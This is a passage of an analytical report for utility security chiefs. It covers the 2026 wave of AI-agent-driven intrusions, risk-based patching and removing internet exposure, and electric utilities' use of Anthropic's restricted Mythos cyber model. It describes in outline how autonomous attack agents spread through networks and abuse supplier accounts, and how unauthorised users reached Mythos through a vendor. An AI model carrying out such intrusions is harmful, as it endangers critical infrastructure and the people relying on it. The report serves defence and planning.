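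According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the FBI later said the ConnectWise break-in "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, whereas Microsoft counted sign-in attempts. The FBI may have meant customers whose systems the stolen application accounts could in principle open.

On 30 October, Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, reported that agents had done part of the work after the break-in in intrusions they had investigated since late August, such as moving between machines and collecting data to steal. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*, a Japanese account of the findings, reports that in one campaign the intruders usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. The victims included industrial automation companies. Some attempts failed because the stolen account had too few permissions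 or because security software on the victims' computers stopped the agents from spreading. This campaign overlaps with the one Microsoft described, so the two reports partly describe the same attackers.

On 16 November, Google again reported on agent-driven attacks. It had found a server on which agents turned newly released patches for web applications into working attacks and launched them without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which have little to do with industrial control. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, but what it had observed so far was unsophisticated.

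The NCSC reported on 24 November a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some led to break-ins and some disrupted the victims' operations. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* summarises the NCSC's view that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities.

On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving the frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give a number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, or say whether any of the incidents touched OT. The same day, the Canadian government disclosed that intruders who appeared to be using AI tools had got into its networks, according to Reuters' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security associates about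 46% of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure it has observed worldwide with ARTEX, 28% with the CyberStrikeAI framework and 14% with the PentAGI framework.

### How much the number of attacks rose

Also on 30 November, Reuters published a survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance companies, which The Business Times reprinted in full as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Most of the companies reported far more breaches in October, and many put the increase at 30% to 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026.

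| Company | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Rapid7's figures matter most to a plant operator. Its vice-president Christiaan Beek described a year-long rise in volume but was wary of claims that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders, because the number of severe incidents had not risen. If that holds elsewhere, the frameworks have so far led to many more small break-ins but few additional disasters. Refinery operators care about the disasters, though a small break-in at a supplier can lead to one. Beek's observation covers a short period, and severe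 incidents may take longer to develop or come to light.

Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that on 29 October alone the company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Companies that sell incident response have reason to exaggerate demand, though turning away paying customers is an unlikely way to advertise. A more serious weakness of the survey is that it counts breaches without establishing how many involved AI. It also gives no separate figure for industrial systems.

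Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said that incident response companies were giving priority to clients with existing contracts and turning down most others, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. An operator that planned to hire help after an attack may find none available. Signing a contract beforehand costs money every year but requires no change to the plant.

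### Old weaknesses, found sooner

CISA, Google, the NCSC and the Canadian centre all concluded that the frameworks had changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the weaknesses they exploit. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, supports this with a larger set of cases. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, none of the AI use that the NCSC had seen in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of organisations suggests, because CISA's alert refers readers to the other bodies' documents and several of the documents discuss the same ConnectWise campaign.

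Attacks can reach new victims without using new techniques. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that obscurity no longer protects anyone. He says skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only automated scanning. Because agents cost little to run, attackers can now search an ordinary organisation's forgotten websites and old, home-made applications.

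Google and the NCSC differ over which old weaknesses matter. Google mentions stolen passwords and unpatched systems. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC says attackers are exploiting years of neglected basic security, such as default passwords, exposed credentials and accounts with too much access, rather than new software bugs or known flaws that owners have failed to patch. If the NCSC is right, prompt patching would not have protected many of the autumn's victims.

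They also found that the frameworks are easy to notice for now. In one case an agent checked its permissions 27 times in 23 seconds, which no human would do. Industrial staff seem less confident about detection. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey had seen adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection, the threat they reported most often. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Both accounts can be accurate, because this malware is different from the frameworks. The survey is still a reason not to rely on attackers being conspicuous, since a burst of activity alerts nobody at a site without monitoring.

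Noticing an attack may not be enough either. "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour," Roth says. That delay is tolerable if the intruders need four hours, the usual time in Google's findings, but too long if they need 15 minutes.

### Directive 26-04

For fixing flaws, CISA's November alert refers organisations to its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June. CISA (2026) describes it as an update of two earlier directives, one of them on systems that people can reach from the internet. US agencies had to order their repairs by four questions, which Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* sets out:

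1. Is the affected equipment exposed?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
3. Can an attacker automate the exploitation?
4. How much technical damage could follow?

The answers together determine the deadline. High-risk flaws need rapid repair, and agencies may defer lower-risk ones. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber, which sells security services and training, uses three days as the benchmark for urgent cases. Deferral is as important as speed because it gives staff time to fix the serious flaws.

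Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA issued the directive partly because AI increases the number of flaws that people find and shortens the time before attackers use them. Google's data support both points. The numbers of disclosed flaws and working attacks nearly doubled between January and August 2026. In August, attackers used 22 flaws before any patch existed, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

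The directive binds federal civilian agencies. It does not apply to their contractors, although agencies must review the contracts of those who run or support federal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). A privately owned power or gas company does not have to follow it. CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, "strongly encourages" everyone else to adopt something similar.

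Most organisations would struggle to comply. The security company Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. That figure covers companies of all kinds, most of which can restart a server at night to install a fix, while plants have to wait for a maintenance window.

### The case for removing exposure first

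Miller argued on 1 December that operators have never been able to patch control systems at an attacker's pace and should stop making that their goal. Three of the directive's four questions depend on the flaw and the attackers, but the owner controls the fourth, exposure, and can take a controller off the public internet this week whatever the supplier or the attackers do. Miller therefore recommends that operators put all control systems behind a single, closely managed point of access and concentrate their efforts on maintaining it.

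The year's evidence mostly favours Miller's order. Miller cites the attacks on Siemens controllers, an incident involving a Canadian water valve and a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of 134,000 industrial control system hosts exposed to the internet. In these cases, whether a system could be reached from the internet mattered more than whether it was patched. The hackers who altered screen readings at exposed American sites needed no software flaw. Removing exposure also works against default passwords and flaws that have no patch yet, which patching cannot fix.

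Another advantage is that the gateway is ordinary IT equipment, which staff can usually patch within days and restart without stopping a turbine. This moves the exposure from the controller to a machine the operator can maintain. The disadvantage is that a flaw in the gateway, or a stolen password for it, now gives an attacker a route to everything behind it, which is why Miller insists on managing the gateway so closely.

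Counting exposed equipment is harder than the advice implies. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) reports that a study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory found 19.6 million OT devices and services on 1.77 million internet addresses in 2024, a much larger figure than Censys's. The study counted services as well as devices, and many of the most common products in it run heating and ventilation in buildings. CISOs have reason to be wary of using any of these totals to estimate the danger to power stations.

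Many owners also have a reason for the connection. In *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected*, Carhart (2026), who handles OT incidents, describes being very frustrated that experienced office security staff keep asking why operators can't simply disconnect such systems. Suppliers often need to log in remotely to solve problems, and an isolated pumping station may have no staff on site. Removing exposure in these places means building another way in, which takes longer than disconnecting the system.

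### A worked example with an invented plant

In this invented example, a plant's control equipment has 400 known flaws. Twelve are in devices that anyone on the internet can reach, with one flaw in each device. The plant has two maintenance windows a year, 182 days apart, and engineers have time to install 100 fixes in each. The last window has just closed.

Under patching alone, the engineers install 100 fixes on each of days 182, 364, 546 and 728. The average flaw stays open for 455 days, or about 15 months, and the last hundred stay open for almost two years. If the engineers ignore exposure when they plan the work, the 12 exposed flaws are spread evenly over the four dates and also wait 455 days on average. If the engineers fix those 12 first, the wait falls to 182 days.

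If the plant removes exposure first, staff spend three days moving the 12 devices behind a gateway and then patch as before. Multiplying the 12 flaws by the number of days each stays reachable gives a rough measure of the plant's exposure to opportunistic attackers.

| Plan | Days until the 12 are off the internet or patched | Exposed flaw-days | Average days until a patch, all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
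| Patch in no particular order | 455 on average | 5,460 | 455 |
| Patch the 12 exposed flaws first | 182 | 2,184 | 455 |
| Remove exposure, then patch | 3 | 36 | 455 |

Removing exposure cuts exposed flaw-days about 60-fold compared with the better of the two patching plans, but it doesn't change the last column. All 400 flaws, including the 12, are still there on day 3, and anyone who gets past the gateway can use them.

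Three days is optimistic for a plant that first has to find its exposed devices and agree new arrangements with suppliers. If the work takes 60 days, the exposed flaw-days rise to 720, still about a third of the 2,184 from waiting for the next window. Removing exposure leaves fewer flaw-days than waiting to patch, as long as staff finish before that window. More engineers would not change this, because even if they could install all 400 fixes in that window, the exposed flaws would wait 182 days for it.

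The assumption that no new flaws appear is also optimistic. The plant can install 200 fixes a year, so the backlog will keep growing if suppliers announce more than 200 new flaws a year. The engineers' most useful work may then be deciding which flaws to leave unfixed.

Help Net Security's *From critical to controlled* (2026), written by someone who does this work in a factory, describes how to check whether a reported flaw poses a real risk. Staff check that the device exists and is in use, that the vulnerable function is switched on, that an attacker could reach it over the network, and what protections are already in place. Scanning software often reports a flaw only because a product has a certain version number. The writer once found seven supposedly vulnerable versions of an Adobe product on one computer, and the findings disappeared after a restart. In a plant, checking by hand may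 have to wait several weeks for downtime, and the writer advises continuing with the other steps in the meantime. These checks could shorten a list of 400 flaws considerably, but a sensible engineer would remove the 12 exposed ones last.

### Entry through suppliers and office networks

Taking a controller off the public internet protects it only from attackers who would connect to it directly. The study that counted 19.6 million exposed devices also reports that more than 70% of attacks on OT begin in office IT. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in that figure because it sells firewalls for the boundary between office and plant, but the Monterrey intrusion did follow the route from office IT. The study's analysis of 27 publicly known incidents from 2000 to 2022 found an average of 185 days of preparatory activity, during which a watchful operator could have caught the intruder. The agents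 in Google's cases completed the office stage of their attacks in hours.

The SANS survey asked how attackers had first got into industrial networks.

| Way in | 2025 | 2026 | Does removing exposure close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices exposed to the internet | 33% | 44% | Yes |
| Compromised suppliers | 21% | 30% | No |
| Removable media, such as USB drives and engineers' laptops | 15% | 24% | No |

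Exposed devices are the most common route and gained the most, 11 percentage points against nine for each of the others. In relative terms, however, removable media grew fastest, by 60%, followed by suppliers at 43% and exposed devices at 33%. The routes that Miller's advice leaves open are therefore growing at least as fast as exposed devices, and they could become the main ones as operators take their controllers off the internet.

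The ConnectWise case shows why supplier risk is hard to manage. Customers saw a trusted application log in with valid credentials, as it did every day. A plant's gateway would likewise accept a login from a supplier's stolen maintenance account. The FBI warned that ARTEX can map the relationships between organisations and use a weaker one to get into a stronger one. The FBI singled out supplier portals, staff tools and old services, which companies watch less closely than their main systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* reports that ConnectWise took its cloud backup service offline while it investigated. This also affected customers who had not been attacked. A utility that keeps its recovery copies with one outside company could lose access to them during a wave of attacks.

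Phishing and stolen accounts also get round the gateway. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports NCSC annual figures in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. Only the attacks on applications and remote services need something exposed. ITPro doesn't give separate shares for the four, so we can't tell how many of these incidents removing exposed systems would have prevented.

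These figures weaken Miller's argument less than they seem to, because an attack that begins in the office often begins with an exposed office system, and the same remedy applies there. Roth argues for applying it throughout a company, under the name "defensive minimalism". The company would keep only the services, supplier connections and long-lived passwords it can justify. Roth says this adds to basics such as phishing-resistant logins, faster patching and offline backups rather than replacing them. CISA likewise recommends limiting exposure together with patching, stronger logins, minimal permissions and segmentation, and says none is enough alone.

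The right first defence depends on what an operator has already done. A water company with a controller on the public internet should follow Miller and disconnect it, because nothing else it could do in a week would help as much. A refiner that took its controllers off the internet years ago gains little from that advice. Its next risks are supplier accounts and the boundary between its office and plant networks.

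### How security chiefs order the work

Mary Rose Martinez, CISO of the American refiner Marathon Petroleum, says in Help Net Security's *Marathon Petroleum’s CISO on OT security automation, supply chain risk* that the air gap, which Harrington already considers rare, is "effectively dissipating" as automation spreads. Marathon puts controls at each layer of the Purdue model and between the layers, so that security work can wait for the plant's normal schedule.

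Martinez and Miller both accept that patches will be late. Miller concentrates protection at the outer edge, while Martinez extends it inwards. The inner controls cost more and need more staff, but they still work when an intruder gets in through a supplier's valid account. In the hypothetical plant, they would protect against attacks using the 388 flaws that removing exposure did not address.

Martinez said that supplier risks are greater where a company has the least visibility and control. Marathon has more control over how outsiders get into its environment than over how suppliers build their products or run their own security, and it has even less visibility into its suppliers' suppliers. Martinez doesn't set out an order of work, but her answer suggests a rough one, because an operator can change its own access rules at once but can press for better products only when a contract comes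 up. Marathon assesses suppliers when it buys something new or when an existing product changes materially, and it writes security terms into contracts. It also values partnerships with important suppliers, partly so that both sides can respond to an attack together. Her answers include no figures or examples, so they give little evidence of how well Marathon is doing.

Benjamin Bachmann, who directs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, says in Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths* (2026) that an air gap typically fails at the first cabinet with a forgotten mobile modem in it. If Bachmann is right, an operator's list of exposed devices will always miss a few, so somebody has to watch the network for them. This is easier in plants than in offices, where traffic is chaotic, because the same industrial devices exchange the same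 messages at the same rhythm for decades. An agent making dozens of checks a minute should therefore stand out. Bilfinger also decides in advance when staff may isolate part of a network, which shortens the hour that worries Roth.

A larger group of security chiefs also put entry points first. Four days after the FBI's notice, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, held an emergency session with more than 800 CISOs, incident responders and researchers, some of whom had already suffered attacks. In its briefing of 25 November, the alliance told companies to lock down the entry points of their three most important applications within the week, according to *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* by Fastly, which sells website protection. The attackers had come in through forgotten systems, systems acquired with other companies, leaked credentials and suppliers' flaws.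 The alliance also advised companies to measure how many fixes they have installed rather than how many problems they have logged. Its advice is for digital businesses, so a plant would need to start with its remote access points instead of its applications.

At B.C. Hydro, the electricity utility in British Columbia, Canada, Rob Antonishen decides what to protect beyond the controls that the rules require. *What comes first when cybersecurity never ends?* (Friesen, 2026) describes him explaining those choices and trying to keep the work from consuming the staff. Required controls are a minimum, and an agent that tries every system it can reach will also try those a regulator hasn't listed. Rules for power equipment could easily leave out systems like the supplier portals and staff tools in the FBI's warning.

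Staff time limits all these plans, including Miller's. Once 12 controllers are behind a gateway, staff have to manage it permanently, including at night, when agents attack as readily as by day. The people who would monitor it often also prepare the next maintenance window. If they spend the autumn responding to alerts, the plant may reach its spring stoppage with fewer than 100 fixes ready to install.

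## Electric utilities' use of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos

In 2026 some American electric utilities began using Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cyber model, to search for security flaws that nobody had reported. Power companies had spent months asking the US government and Anthropic for access, according to Infobae's summary of a November Bloomberg report. Martin Strasburger, who runs corporate and information security at Duke Energy, one of the largest American power companies, said access came at the end of summer.

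### From the April launch to Duke Energy's access

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start before attackers had models of similar ability. The named launch partners were mostly technology organisations, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, along with the bank JPMorganChase, and none was a power company. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

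A week later, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) pointed out that water and gas companies with little money for new technology stood to gain a lot from the model. But the US government, which usually connects such companies with technology suppliers, was in a dispute with Anthropic and had spent a year cutting CISA's resources.

On 2 June Anthropic said it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, from sectors including power and water. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic would not name the new organisations.

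Organisations chosen in June did not necessarily have the model that month, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This could explain the apparent conflict with Strasburger's date. Many of the newcomers were software suppliers and some were foreign, so "power" did not necessarily mean an American utility.

On 12 June the US government then ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both off for every customer to comply. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a defined group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Red Hot Cyber's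 *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos 5 for Critical US Organizations* (2026). In late August Anthropic was still working with the government to give more such organisations access.

The most likely explanation is that utilities got access in stages, and that Duke either got it late or was not among the 150. Anthropic has not published the list, so another power company may have started in June.

Infobae reports that Duke and other utilities are testing the models and building them into their defences, but it doesn't name the others or give the number of flaws found or fixed. Centrii, which secures renewable energy sites, said on 5 November that Anthropic had approved it as well. There is good evidence that power companies have the model, but very little about how much it helps them. Most published results come from software companies and open-source projects.

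### What a utility may scan

Under the October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an approved organisation may use the model on its own code, products and infrastructure. A power company typically owns the code of its customer website, some forecasting tools and the scripts that move data between systems. It can fix this code without asking anyone. The code includes the kind of in-house applications that Roth expects attackers' agents to search.

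Controllers, protective relays and control-room software are harder to scan because their suppliers own the code and seldom share it. A utility can still test how the equipment behaves, preferably on a spare unit or a digital twin. The rules also cover independent research into other companies' products, provided the researcher reports flaws privately first, as is customary.

Industrial products also contain open-source code, which anyone can read. In its own scans, Anthropic found a serious flaw in open62541, an open-source implementation of a standard that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and another in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The wolfSSL flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. A utility without Mythos can benefit from this work once its suppliers adopt the corrected code.

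Defenders also use the model for tasks other than scanning code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model helped a bank in the programme stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. GE Vernova's Woods counted this kind of fraud among the leading threats to energy companies.

### From a finding to a repaired plant

A suspected flaw is unconfirmed until someone reproduces it. Six outside security firms do most of this checking for the open-source code that Anthropic scans. They reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the people who maintain the code.

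Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a code-scanning tool that has run on Mythos 5 since 21 August. The tool gives each finding a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested correction, and someone at the company has to approve every patch. Users see these results but cannot give Mythos other instructions, which makes misuse harder.

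The next step depends on who owns the code.

| Whose code | Who writes the fix | What the utility waits for |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's own software | Its developers, perhaps starting from the model's suggestion | Its own review and tests |
| An open-source component inside a product | The project's maintainers, often volunteers | The maintainers, then the supplier, then a maintenance window |
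| A supplier's controller or control-room software | The supplier | The supplier's tests, the utility's tests, then a maintenance window |

A utility can fix a flaw by itself only when the flaw is in its own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, companies used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code.

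Faster patch writing helps a plant less than it helps an office. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos had found. If a supplier took the same time, and the hypothetical plant had maintenance windows 182 days apart, a fix arriving at a random time would wait another 91 days on average, for a total of 105 days. If Mythos wrote the fix in one day, the total would fall by about an eighth, to 92 days. Including the time the supplier and the plant spend on testing would make the saving proportionally smaller.

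Finding more flaws can make a plant less safe for a while. Researchers conventionally publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch appears. The invented plant has roughly a three in four chance of waiting more than 45 days for its next patching window, so attackers could study the flaw while the plant still had it. Until then, the plant would depend on compensating controls.

Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global in July that industry and government had to produce patches and other protections as quickly as AI finds flaws. Suppliers may be able to produce patches that quickly, but to install them at the same pace, utilities would have to stop plants more often or build them so that engineers can update one controller while another takes over.

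### Anthropic's counts of flaws found and fixed

Anthropic's public dashboard covers only the open-source code that Anthropic itself scans. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's early figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
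| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number without a known fix tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The figures for the two dates are also not perfectly comparable, because in November Anthropic stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates, and the later figures include findings from other Claude models.

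Each row counts something different. The first row includes every crash or theory that a model produced before anyone checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed bugs include some that someone else had already reported and some that the maintainers will probably never fix. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without this outside check, so some may not be real. A flaw counts as "fixed" once a patch exists, whether or not anyone has installed it.

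The dashboard does not count flaws that partners find in their own software, so it would leave out any that Duke finds. In May Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Infobae reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but it took that figure from Centrii, which attributed it to Anthropic. A CISO should find the original source before citing the figure to a board.

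In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy" about the May figures, that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is sound, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The company also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check the details against it.

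In May, Anthropic said that there were few patches partly because the reports were still within the usual 90 days, and that many more would follow. By November that period had long passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have no known fix, unless a large share were duplicates. The later figures do support Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

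Some of the reports may not have deserved a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% that severe. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who confirmed one of five Mythos findings as a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to show much, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. Still, if a utility's engineers chose the 100 fixes for a maintenance window by the model's ratings alone, they could spend much of it on flaws that the software's own developers consider minor.

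### Sensitive data in an outside company's hands

Using a model to search a utility's systems produces data on how they work and where they are weak. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse. By default, people may review work that its automatic checks flag. Organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

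That plan would suit utilities, which according to Infobae are still working out how to use the models without exposing sensitive information about their networks. In the meantime, a utility could limit the risk by starting with office code and leaving out network diagrams and controller settings. It would lose some of the benefit, because without information on how systems connect, a model can't identify which flaws an attacker could reach.

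Even if the data stays secure, it can cause legal trouble. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* argues that a list of known but unfixed flaws could become evidence in a lawsuit after a breach, although no court has ruled on this. A utility that scans thoroughly but can patch only twice a year will have a long list. That gives lawyers a reason to discourage scanning, which would be bad because the flaws exist whether or not anyone records them. A record of the compensating control applied to each flaw would help the utility in court and in operating the plant.

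Reuters reported in April that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, says that three people were involved, and that Anthropic revoked their access and reported no other problem of this kind. The bulletin describes use of the model and does not mention any theft of partners' findings. A utility's own access could leak in the same way, through a contractor. The analyst Carmi Levy warned in June that a larger programme would give attackers more targets.

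### Dependence on a few developers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out on 9 June that developers now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Three days later, the order on Mythos 5 showed that a government can also make that decision. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable the model.

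A two-week interruption to code scanning does little harm to a utility that already has more findings than it can fix. Losing an intrusion-detection tool would be more serious, so a CISO has reason to be more cautious about relying on Mythos for that. Operators outside the United States need even more caution, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals and American organisations got the model back first. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and a federal clearinghouse for software flaws may give American utilities alternatives.

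The harm from losing Mythos also depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. Schneier says it is not better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic points to Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in Firefox version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search, but effort alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Even so, Anthropic says publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Duke could therefore have scanned much of its own code with those models during the months it waited, and perhaps did.

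### The access tiers introduced in October

On 6 October Anthropic divided its verification programme into three tiers, each of which includes Mythos 5.1 and later versions.

| Tier | Work allowed | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, studying malware, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
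| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify a company for the top tier. The company must show that it has authority to test grid systems and explain what work it cannot do with Red Team Access, and the US government takes part in the review. All three tiers prohibit causing physical damage.

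Utilities spent months asking for access to Mythos, but a power company that applies for Defense Access now could have a decision within two days if Anthropic meets its target. Using the model through one of the large cloud providers takes about five more business days. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access, the top tier, without new approval for current models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A utility that joined Glasswing in August therefore gets that tier automatically, while one of the same size that applies in December has to justify its request.

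Applicants for Defense Access must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and access keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December, the second proof must be one that phishing cannot steal, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. These conditions reduce the chance of another leak like April's, but they could shut out the operators with the weakest security, who have the most vulnerabilities to find.

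Anthropic may also refuse organisations when it cannot verify their identity, or when someone could compel them to hand over their access. The second condition could affect a state-owned foreign utility even if its security is excellent.

### Two readings of the April announcement

Energy companies had to judge the risk from Mythos in April, long before any of them could try it. POWER called the implications for the sector "immediate and serious". It argued that because the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that prioritizes security, it could very likely find weaknesses in old utility control systems. It also quoted Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, who predicted that within months sophisticated attack ability would be "available to anyone with a credit card and compute". Its advice included listing all software, combining separate monitoring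 systems and patching faster.

Diana Kelley, the CISO of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, was calmer. In TechTarget's *'Take a breath'*, she said that AI models had already been helping attackers find flaws quickly, so Mythos was less of a break with the past than some headlines suggested. She said companies should test their own systems with such tools and fix weaknesses they had neglected for years. She also advised security chiefs to explain to the board which AI the company and its main suppliers were using and what risks that created, rather than defend themselves against a headline. On 16 April, *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from the water sector's security body WaterISAC, similarly described the model as a change in the speed and scale of existing threats, not a new class of attack.

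Attackers gained cheap AI tools within months, much as Arora had predicted. But the NCSC found that the autumn's attacks mostly exploited long-neglected security weaknesses, which is closer to what Kelley had told companies to worry about.

For a plant, the two kinds of advice differ most on patching. POWER recommended patching faster, although it acknowledged that updates to substations and power plants can take months or years. Kelley suggested asking which known weaknesses a company can tolerate. An engineer who cannot stop a turbine until spring can answer that question now and add compensating controls for the weaknesses the company cannot tolerate.

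## Subsidised tools and shared programmes for smaller operators

Duke Energy had a security department to use Mythos when it gained access, but many water utilities have nobody dedicated to security. According to the Cyber Readiness Institute, which offers free security training, more than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many run ageing equipment with minimal IT or security staff. In a small town, the person responsible for security may be the plant manager or the contractor who set up the office computers. Continuous AI testing would require new checks whenever the software changes, and somebody to act on the results each time.

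Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked attackers struck drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states in July 2026. In many cases the attackers locked operators out of their networks, and several places temporarily lost their water supply.

Small operators depend heavily on the companies that make their equipment, and those companies were late to get the strongest AI tools. Josh Corman, who runs a research project on protecting water utilities, said in written testimony to a House of Representatives hearing in May that Anthropic's Project Glasswing included no industrial control system vendors (Corman, 2026). Anthropic widened the programme in June, but a town without security staff would probably gain more from a supplier that scans the controllers it makes than from direct access to the tools.

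Four programmes from 2026 aim to help.

| Programme | Who pays | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | US government, from existing budgets | Unclear | Software flaws that staff have confirmed and ranked, with coordinated patches |
| Cybersecurity Accelerator Program | Department of Energy | Publicly owned power utilities | An assessment of IT and OT security, and a public award |
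| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI, mostly in credit for its own products | Essential services, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers with few security resources | AI models, training and technical support |
| Project Watershed 250 | The White House, Texas and technology companies contribute | Texas water utilities | Free security assessments and help with repairs |

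### The June order and Gold Eagle

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order behind Gold Eagle. It gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help "local utilities", rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including, "where appropriate", the most capable AI models.

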